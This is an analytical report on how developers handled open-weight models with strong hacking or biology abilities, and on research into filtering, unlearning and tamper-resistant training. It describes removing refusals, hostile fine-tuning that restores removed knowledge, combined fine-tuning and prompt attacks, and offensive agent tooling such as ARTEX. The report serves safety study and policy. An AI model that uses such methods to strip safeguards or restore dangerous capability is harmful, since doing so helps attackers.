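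Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 more cautiously. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" late in training. On 869 tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks, the model solved 130 when it had six hours for each, while GLM-5.2 solved 39. Z.ai called the ability "emergent", but Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be right, because according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its ability to exploit them rose more than the company had intended.

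During the two-week delay before the weights came out, Z.ai tested and strengthened its safety controls and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Z.ai also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights. Its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). Axios reports that more than 1,000 of the flaws were of critical or high severity, while IlSoftware.it describes 1,097 as medium to high.

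These warnings are the most useful part of the case, because a flaw remains fixed no matter who has the model. But two weeks is short compared with the 90 days software makers often get, and some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel and other widely used software that organisations can be slow to update. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, which could keep helping their maintainers after the release.

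The model card gives no results from the safety review. Z.ai had announced the length of the delay before it finished the review, and it published the weights on schedule. Outsiders don't know what finding would have extended the delay. Three days into it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such strong hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but Axios reports that Z.ai also acknowledged it would be unable to control how people used or altered the model after release.

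*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while the main model's weights were apparently still on hold. GLM-5.3-Flash later built a working browser attack for about $20. A developer who delays a model because of a dangerous ability should test the smaller versions for the same ability before releasing them.

The licence for GLM-5.3 requires some large companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before they offer the model as a hosted service, according to IlSoftware.it. This requirement may improve safeguards on popular services, but it does not affect someone who runs a private copy and ignores the licence.

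### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 and Qwen4-Max

Three months after K3, Moonshot changed its approach by removing hacking material from the data and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general programming skills. The Indian Express quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the removal, but it still did better than K3.

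The stated aim is looser than it sounds if "absolute frontier" includes closed models, because it then rules out only an open-weight model that is better at hacking than every other model. Closed models are usually months ahead, so an open-weight model could be far over a fixed threshold and still meet the aim.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's first and largest round. The removal therefore probably limited what the model learned in this later training but left intact what K3 had already learned. Anyone can still download K3 itself.

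Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says Moonshot gave an unusually frank account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks, but adds that nobody outside the company could check its figures before it released the weights. Outsiders still can't verify the size of the reduction, because they can test only the published model and not the version without the reduction.

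Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 11 days after the launch. It had also published K3's weights 11 days after that model's launch, so the interval was probably routine and not an extra precaution.

Ding and Anderson say Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, but they give no scores and don't explain the method. That month Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' hacking ability, and soon their ability in biology, would become strong enough to make real harm possible.

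But Tencent had already published a preview version with 770 billion weights. In the model card, *Hy4 Preview*, Tencent wrote that it would rather release early and hear what breaks. The known problems it listed were that the model reasons for too long and checks its own work too much. Releasing early is a sensible way to find ordinary faults like these but a poor way to find dangerous abilities, because nobody can recall the preview. If it had the hacking functions that Tencent later reduced, people who want them can keep using it.

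Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without its weights. Ding and Anderson place the launch among Chinese companies' moves to limit hacking, but they quote no explanation from Alibaba. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that the company had kept the weights of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max closed while publishing weaker models. In August it planned to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first open release at that scale, according to Quartz (2026). A return to the earlier business policy is therefore another possible reason for withholding Qwen4-Max's weights.

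### Comparing the responses

| Model | Evidence behind the decision | Response | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Convincing text, but no measure of the danger | Larger versions in steps over nine months | The reasons, and that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| gpt-oss | Malicious fine-tuning and outside review | Delay, then release | Scores and an outline of the method, but no cut-offs |
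| Inkling | Internal tests, four outside testers and helpful-only versions | Release on marginal risk | Types of test and conclusions |
| Kimi K3 | General scores, then a government assessment | Release on schedule | General scores, and the agencies' findings |
| GLM-5.3 | Unexpectedly high hacking scores | Two-week delay with early access for security partners | Hacking scores and flaws found, but no review results |
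| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking tests with and without data removal | Weakened model, then release | The aim and both scores |
| Hy4 | No reported test results | Weakened model, after an open preview | That Tencent had reduced hacking functions |
| Qwen4-Max | No reported test results | No open weights | No reported reason |

Releasing a model because it adds little risk beyond that of models already available is quick and preserves the benefits of openness. This approach works best for a model that is clearly weaker than those models and below a fixed threshold. It works badly near the threshold, because the comparison can look reassuring even when every model in it is dangerous.

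The value of delaying a release depends on what people do with the time. OpenAI used its delay to produce evidence about gpt-oss, and Z.ai used at least some of its delay to help defenders. A delay is most useful when the developer says beforehand what result would extend it. Releasing a model in stages also gives defenders a head start and shows how people use the model, but it works only if the developer is willing to stop before the last stage.

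Of these responses, only weakening the model can still limit misuse after the weights are public. It also makes the model less useful to defenders, and how much it helps depends on how easily other people can restore the lost ability. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but cannot eliminate the risk.

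Withholding the weights is the safest of the five options for a model that may be over a threshold in biology, where defences improve slowly. It is also the worst option for people who need a private or adaptable model.

Nobody can say how much harm any of these decisions prevented. If Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 on 14 August, attackers would have had it two weeks earlier, but there is no way to know how many more attacks would have followed. Similarly, the lack of obvious harm from GPT-2 could mean that OpenAI's caution worked or that the model was never dangerous. The cases are also a biased sample that underrepresents the most cautious decisions, because a developer that abandons a model after a worrying test may leave no public record.

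Motives are hard to separate too. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools about a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, and the releases from Tencent and Alibaba followed in November. Training on that scale probably takes longer than a week, so Moonshot likely chose its approach before the proposal appeared, though it may have known the proposal was coming. About two months before the proposal, Z.ai had already delayed GLM-5.3, so the proposal can't easily explain that decision. But Axios reported at the time of the delay that the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models.

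Companies have financial reasons both to release a model's weights and to withhold them. Releasing the weights of a strong model attracts developers and publicity. Offering a model only as a hosted service, as Alibaba did, brings in revenue from everyone who uses it. Moonshot had recently raised funds at a valuation of about $50 billion and was considering a Hong Kong listing in early 2027, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). A major attack traced to its model could have damaged that plan.

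A developer's motive matters less if it commits in advance. If it published the test result that would make it withhold a model's weights, outsiders could check whether it kept to that rule without guessing its reasons. None of the developers in these cases is known to have published such a rule before testing its model.

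## Experiments in removing dangerous capabilities from the weights

A refusal keeps a model from sharing what it knows, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Researchers have therefore tried to build models that lack the dangerous knowledge altogether, so that someone who removes the refusals gains little. The model should still be good at everything else. They have tried three methods:

- Data filtering leaves hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.
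- Unlearning trains a finished model to forget a subject.
- Alteration-resistant training tries to arrange the weights so that later fine-tuning restores the subject slowly or not at all.

Developers get the full benefit of filtering only if they do it before the main training run, which is by far the most expensive part of making a model. Unlearning and most alteration-resistant training can wait until after testing, which would suit a near-threshold model better, but they work much less well.

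### Training a model without hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is a study by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch that were nearly identical except in how their training data was filtered. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

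The filter's first stage searched every document for terms that a language model had compiled from research papers on hazardous biology. About 91% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. In the second stage, a small classifier checked whether each remaining document was actually about hazardous biology. Together, the two stages added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training run.

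To measure the effect, the team used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Anyone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of them right. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model judges each option separately. Guessing scores about 25% on either version. These are the results, in percentages:

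| Filtering | Hazardous biology, options together | Hazardous biology, options separate | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the last part of training | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

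The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were presented separately. With the options presented together, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though some of that may be skill at multiple-choice tests. Filtering barely changed the general scores.

The unfiltered model was also weak at biology. The team stopped training once it reached 50% on the original questions, only four percentage points above the score from always picking the longest answer. The result is encouraging, but it shows only that filtering can stop a weak model from learning the little it would have learned, and a near-threshold model would be far more capable.

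### How long the effect lasts

The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). That was more than ten times what defences added after training had achieved.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text didn't change their scores on hazardous biology knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a trained model's processing of hazardous text. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary reasons, so they could remove a fragile defence without meaning to.

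Each run took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, so O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the difficulty of finding the right text. The public question set and its accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could probably afford to assemble one.

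The filtered models failed a simpler test, in which the relevant information was supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put each one to the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

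How much this failure matters depends on who is using the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could read it themselves, so the model adds little. The trial of novices by Scale AI and SecureBio partly supports that view, because AI gave no advantage on the one task for which everyone had the key paper. But a novice may need a model to explain the paper, and models can now search the web on their own. A model that lacks knowledge of a field may be bad at searching for information about it, as people are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

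### Finer filters

Filtering out whole documents is crude because a model can still learn from stray sentences in the documents that remain. GPT-2 learned some French from stray sentences in English web pages, and a model could learn virology the same way. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology.

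The largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps widened as models got larger. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. Filtering also made the model easier to control, since it learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing ordinary questions more often.

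The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model learned, and restoring the knowledge takes far less effort than that number suggests. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as an unlearned model to catch up with the unfiltered one. A model trained with whole-document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*, needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearned model. The advantage of document filtering may therefore be smaller than *Deep Ignorance* suggests, although the two studies compared filtering with different defences and measured recovery differently. Larger models also needed less text, as a proportion of their original training, to recover.

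Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also tested the removal of medical knowledge, but did more than filter the text. During the main training run, they alternated ordinary training on filtered text with training that pushed the model away from predicting medical text. A model with 1 billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up as it did after filtering alone. If the same is true of hazardous biology, this would hinder an attacker more than a twentyfold increase in the computing required, because attackers are more likely to lack specialist text than computing power. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved as models got bigger.

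The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data, much as Evo 2's developers left out some viruses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats as an open question whether the findings about language models apply to biological models. The study trains protein models of several sizes on data filtered to different degrees and measures how much computing it takes to recover the lost ability. Developers of any open-weight model could usefully report that measure, because a model's score at release is a poor guide to what other people can restore.

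All of these experiments used models that are small by current standards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Why halving the biology data did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had less encouraging results with a much larger model, gpt-oss. When training it, OpenAI reused an older filter for hazardous material and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To test the effect, OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not had the same cut, and compared the two. gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict, although Wallace and colleagues had expected o4-mini to do better.

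They drew the hopeful conclusion that if halving the data reduces a model's performance so little, attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. That is plausible for general biology, but the argument applies less to the particular documents that OpenAI's filter removed.

The results most likely differ from those of *Deep Ignorance* because halving is a weak form of filtering. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer discards half of all documents at random, the chance that all ten disappear is 1 in 1,024, so the fact almost certainly stays in the training data. If the developer only reduces how often the model trains on each document, no fact disappears at all. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove every document on their subject and accepted the loss of many harmless ones.

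The tests also differed. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* mostly ask for facts, while several of OpenAI's ask a model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, which depends more on reasoning and general science. A model could lose some facts and still do well at finding those mistakes.

The comparison between o4-mini and gpt-oss is also loose, because the models differ in much besides their biology data. Isolating the effect of filtering would have required training a second gpt-oss without it, which would have been very expensive. Casper and colleagues conclude from the two results that filtering can work but that its success depends on the details, and they complain that developers seldom say how much they filtered.

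Model size could be another reason. Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but their largest model was far smaller than gpt-oss. For now, the gpt-oss result is good evidence against moderate filtering but weak evidence against thorough filtering.

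### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's work on hacking provided the with-and-without comparison that OpenAI lacked. According to Maier, the company noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during later training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks, and removed both before release.

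Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for all but GLM-5.3, whose score comes from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report:

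| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal (unreleased) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen 57.2 points from K3's level. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about one-sixth.

Scores near 100% have little room to move, so the change in percentage points may understate the effect. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. On CAISI's scale, where a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of success by ten, K3.1 Pro would have gained about 512 points over K3 without the removal. If we treat the tasks as equally hard, the removal erased about 140 of those points, just over a quarter of the gain.

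More attempts could recover much of the loss. If attempts were independent, the released model would succeed about 42% of the time on a single try, and a fourth try would bring its score to 89%. Real attempts aren't independent, because the model will fail some tasks every time. Still, someone with a private copy can keep trying as long as they can pay for the computing.

The removal moved K3.1 Pro from first to second among open-weight models on this test, behind DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. That fits Moonshot's stated aim, but the released model is still very capable. IT之家 lists its ExploitBench score as 74.7%, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3. In CAISI's tests that summer, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% on the same benchmark. The testers probably used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but K3.1 Pro seems very unlikely to be below a threshold that OpenAI thought its own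 models might have reached in February.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Some of the difference between *Deep Ignorance* and K3.1 Pro comes from when filtering began. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training, while Moonshot began with the already trained K3. Filtering from the start might have removed more than a sixth of the gain.

The subjects also differ, because much of what makes biology dangerous is particular facts, such as which change had which effect or which step of a procedure tends to fail. These facts appear in a fairly small number of specialist documents, and a model trained without them is unlikely to infer them from unrelated material such as physics textbooks.

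Hacking relies on far fewer facts of this kind. A model finds a flaw by reading code closely for behavior its author didn't intend, as a good programmer does when fixing bugs. It exploits the flaw by writing and testing more code. Hacking and programming skills are therefore closely connected, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3. Moonshot removed the material that was explicitly about security, and most of the improvement remained. To remove the rest, it would probably have had to make the model worse at programming, which is what most customers want it for.

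Models can also practice hacking more easily than biology. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a test program worked, while testing an idea in biology requires somebody to do an experiment. A model can therefore improve at hacking by trial and error, without any specialist documents.

Casper and colleagues note that the effects of filtering seem to last when it covers a whole scientific field, and that it seems to work less well on narrow topics within one. A developer who wants a lasting effect in biology may therefore have to remove a lot of ordinary virology, which people need to develop vaccines and treat infections. Some of them could use a hosted model that has the knowledge, but this would not work for a hospital that needs to keep its records on its own machines.

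Filtering training data is a poor way to change a model's general behaviour. In experiments, filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models less safe, apparently because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a few documents contain it, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no special knowledge.

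### Unlearning and resistance to alteration

A method that worked on a finished model would be far more convenient. According to Casper and colleagues, the best safety training and unlearning methods fail within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Developers of methods meant to resist such tampering often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

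Part of that gap may come from the difference between steps and examples, since one step usually uses several examples. Each step in *Deep Ignorance* used 16, so 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples. But the outside testers also tried attacks that the designers hadn't prepared for, and a defence trained against one kind of alteration often fails against another. The defences that last longest tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

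O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that helps explain these failures. Fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over what a model has learned and leave the underlying knowledge in place, so a little more fine-tuning can bring it back. This would also explain why filtering lasts longer, since a filtered model has no such knowledge to recover.

Another idea is to teach a model false information about dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to include errors, then added the results to the training data of another model. This didn't improve on filtering the training data, and it often raised the trained model's scores on tests of hazardous biology. They suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

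Casper and colleagues suggested applying such methods for longer, or during the main training run. Glarou and Jaggi have since applied them during the main run with good results, but the methods are then no longer convenient, because the developer must again decide before training whether to use them.

### Can removal bring a model below the line?

Removing hacking capabilities has so far delayed them very little. Excluding the effect of removal, Moonshot's models improved by 57.2 points on the company's test in about 100 days. At that pace, the 9.5 points lost to removal equal 17 days of progress, or 27 days on CAISI's scale. A month's delay helps people patching browsers, but it doesn't bring a model that is over a threshold safely below it.

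For biology, thoroughly filtering the training data could plausibly keep a model below a threshold for helping novices. To show this, the developer would have to filter from the start of training, then fine-tune a copy on the missing subject and test it with access to scientific papers and a web browser. If the copy still scored well below the threshold, that would be much better evidence than a high refusal rate. No developer of a leading open-weight model is known to have published such a result.

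Even then, the removal would protect against misuse by novices only until one skilled group restored the knowledge and posted the new weights. In biology that could take years, which is about as long as defenders need.

Filtering also can't resolve an unclear test result on a finished model. A developer who learns that the model may exceed a dangerous capability threshold can retrain it at great expense, apply a fragile unlearning method, or rely on delay and restricted access. To have a better option, developers would need to filter hazardous biology from training data routinely, before they know how capable a model will be. Routine filtering also doesn't single out any model as dangerous.

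## Measuring where released models go and how they are misused

Nobody keeps a register of who has a copy of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot monitor private copies. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs: download counts, altered versions that people post online, traffic through hosting services, and servers that their owners have left visible on the internet. These signs mostly reveal ordinary users and careless criminals. Someone who downloads a model once and runs it privately appears only as one download among millions.

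### Downloads

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked downloads of about 1,500 leading open-weight language models from Hugging Face. By March 2026 the total had reached 2.04 billion, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion and American models for 723 million. Small models dominate, as some of the counts up to 23 May 2026 show:

| Model | Weights | Downloads |
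|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B | 2 billion | 206.8 million |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 152.4 million |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | About 20 billion | 68.3 million |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | About 117 billion | 37.8 million |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 24.8 million |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | More than 250 billion | 11.7 million |

About three-quarters of all downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. The models most likely to be near a dangerous threshold are much larger, so total downloads are a poor measure of how far those models have spread.

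Download counts can be too high or too low. Every request for a model's files counts as a download, so a program that fetches the same small model for a nightly test adds 365 downloads a year without adding a user. But the counts miss some use, because a company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines, hosting firms keep their own copies, and some people use other sites, such as ModelScope. Automated requests mostly inflate the figures for small models, so the real gap between small and large models is probably narrower than the table shows.

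To compare like with like, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in the same size class at the same age:

relative adoption = downloads after *t* days / tenth-ranked model's downloads after *t* days.

On this measure, gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Z.ai's GLM-5 went from 6 after a week to 20 after a month, then fell to 7 after three months as the comparison figure rose. A government worried about a particular large model could use this measure to see within a month whether the model was spreading unusually fast. A low score is less informative. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout the period Lambert and Brand monitored after its release, yet by late May it had 16 million downloads, the fourth-highest among the largest models.

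### Derivatives and copies without refusals

A derivative is a model made by altering another model's released weights. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models received 21% of Hugging Face downloads, models with further general training 16%, and compressed versions 4%. A count of original models alone would therefore miss about two-fifths of downloads. Models altered more than once accounted for 7% of downloads.

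Researchers build family trees of models mainly from tags, which uploaders can add to a derivative to name its parent. Lambert and Brand use these tags to count the new derivatives in each family. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about 2 million models on Hugging Face and also draws on model cards, the descriptions that accompany the files. Creation dates help to put a family's models in order, except for the oldest ones, because Hugging Face lists every model created before a certain date as created on that date.

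The reliability of a tag depends on the person who adds it. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the tag out, and spammers can add thousands of worthless entries. Lambert and Brand attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam, although they had already dropped derivatives with five downloads or fewer. They also exclude copies merely repackaged to run on home computers. This suits a study of who builds on whose work, but a study of misuse should include those copies, since they are the easiest for an amateur to run.

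Counts of models without refusals have similar problems. CBS News found about 8,000 entries under one common label, or about 0.4% of 2 million models. Several of those entries may be the same altered model in different sizes or formats. The count also leaves out altered models that people keep private or post under an ordinary name. For a near-threshold model, it would be more useful to know how many days passed before the first working copy without refusals appeared, and whether it kept the original's abilities. The total number of copies matters much less, because everyone can use the same good copy.

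### Tracing where a model came from

The Japanese government's AI programme partly funded Rakuten AI 3.0, which launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The company Abeja's model from the same programme is built on Qwen, as is Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion.

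A configuration file is a short text file that comes with the weights. It specifies how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how they fit together. A company can change the model's name in the file, but if it enters the wrong dimensions the model won't run. Matching dimensions strongly suggest a shared origin but don't prove it, because a company could copy DeepSeek's published design and use it to train a new model from scratch.

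Comparing two models' weights can establish whether one was derived from the other. Models that start from different random numbers end up with unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. If a tester compares a million weights in one model with those in the same positions in an unrelated model, the correlation should be close to zero, and chance would typically move it by only about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. Ordinary fine-tuning changes each weight so little that the correlation between parent and derivative stays close to 1. A false match by chance is therefore practically impossible. The tester is more likely to miss a real match, because someone can rearrange a model's internal units without changing its answers. The tester then has to work out which units correspond before comparing the weights.

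If the suspect model is available only as a hosted service, testers have to compare answers. They give the same prompts to the suspect, its possible parent and several unrelated models, and check whether the suspect's answers match the possible parent's unusually often. This evidence is weaker because two models may respond alike without sharing any weights if one was trained on the other's answers. The US government accuses Moonshot of training a model on answers from Anthropic's models.

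Error rates matter most when somebody searches for derivatives without a particular suspect in mind. For example, a test might catch 90% of true derivatives and wrongly flag 1% of unrelated models. Among 2 million models, 500 of them true derivatives, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag about 20,000, so only about 2% of the flagged models would be derivatives. The same test would be quite useful for checking one company's model after a tip-off.

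### Traffic on routing services

Routing services pass users' requests to a company that hosts the model they want. The best-known one, OpenRouter, publishes figures on the tokens it handles, which show how much people use a model rather than how often they download it.

A model's downloads and its share of traffic can differ a lot. By January 2026, DeepSeek had 128 million cumulative downloads, a small fraction of Qwen's, but 31% of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand could see on OpenRouter. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and had 27% of that traffic by January, with no comparable rise in downloads. Meta's Llama had the second-highest download total, yet its recorded share had fallen to zero by August 2025. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures only for each month's ten most used open models, so the zero may mean that no Llama model was in the top ten.

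Shares also depend on which models are counted in the total. Lambert and Brand put Chinese models at 73% of open-model traffic in January 2026. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, reported in August that Chinese models had close to 60% of OpenRouter's tokens, nearly triple their January share, which implies about 20% in January. Rogin and Frankel's total includes closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT, which explains most of the difference between the two January figures.

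OpenRouter cannot track usage by people who run their own copies or buy directly from DeepSeek. Token counts are also a poor guide to the number of users, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can use very large numbers of tokens. One hacking campaign in October 2026 used about 36 billion tokens in two weeks, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026).

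### Who can run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up half a byte, the model needs

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes of memory, before it has read a word. This is how many of various machines it would take to hold the weights:

| Machine | Memory | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 16 gigabytes | 88 |
| High-end gaming card | 24 gigabytes | 59 |
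| Nvidia H100 chip | 80 gigabytes | 18 |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 gigabytes | 3 |

Moonshot's published files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, which raises the number of H100s needed to 20, but these still fit in three servers. The recommended set-up has at least 64 chips, probably because the model also needs working memory for long conversations and has to answer many people quickly.

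At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, renting three servers would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day. The 64-chip version would cost about $3,100 a day. Cloud companies, specialised AI hosts, governments and large businesses own such machines, and other people can rent them.

Most attackers have little reason to run a model on their own rented servers, because buying tokens is much cheaper. Spider's Web reports that the security company Check Point put the cost of the 36 billion tokens at $700 to $1,500, or between two and four cents per million. The attackers used DeepSeek and Kimi models, though it is unclear which Kimi model. Renting three servers for the same two weeks would have cost about $16,000, and those servers would have struggled with the load, which averaged nearly 30,000 tokens a second. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports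 that as of August the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had not recorded any incidents involving Kimi K3, and that its researchers thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run.

Anyone who wants to misuse the largest models will probably go through a company that hosts the model or rents out the chips. A host knows which account is using the model, how the customer pays and how much they use, and it may be able to read the requests. But someone can run a small model such as gpt-oss-20b on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory without any company noticing.

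A company that only rents out chips can usually see little more than that they are in use. Hosts may also be wrong about who their customers are. Amazon used decoy servers to record attackers' activity in October and early November 2026, and found a large operation that stole the keys people use to pay for AI services. The thieves used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). In the host's records, this activity would have appeared to come from the victims.

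Requests can also pass through several companies. The security researcher HD Moore sent nearly 2 million requests to AI services, each containing a unique fake secret, and tracked where the secrets appeared. UA.News' *Дослідження виявило витоки секретів у ланцюгах ШІ-сервісів*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, says some American hosts were reselling a Chinese developer's models. Requests that Moore sent through those hosts led to visits from the developer's systems. The company that takes a customer's request may therefore not run the model, and an investigator seeking records may have to follow a chain of resellers across borders.

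### Scanning the internet for exposed servers

Security companies can also look for AI software from outside, by contacting millions of internet addresses and checking which ones reply in a way that is typical of a certain program. In July, Underhill (2026) reported in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* that Censys, which runs such scans, saw the number of exposed AI tools grow by more than 60% in nine months. This growth shows that more people are running AI tools carelessly, but not how many are running them behind a firewall, where a scanner gets no reply.

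The most revealing scans so far concern ARTEX, a program that a Chinese developer published in July 2026 for authorised security testing. ARTEX is a harness that connects a separate model to hacking tools and divides the work among several AI agents. Criminals and state-linked groups soon adopted it. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies, translations and a commercial edition kept circulating, much as copies of a withdrawn open-weight model would.

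Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counts 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point, 1,608 of them live. Censys' *ARTEX* (2026), published on the same day, counts 1,465. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026), about 650 of those were in two blocks of identically configured machines, which leaves roughly 815 that look like separate installations, 44% fewer than Censys' total.

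Not every ARTEX installation is criminal. Censys found other software that it classes as a threat on 155 of the 1,465 machines, but that class includes a scanning program that ARTEX's own developer made and that legitimate testers also use. Because ARTEX works with many models, researchers cannot count copies of any one model by counting control panels. They need to see inside the installations to do that.

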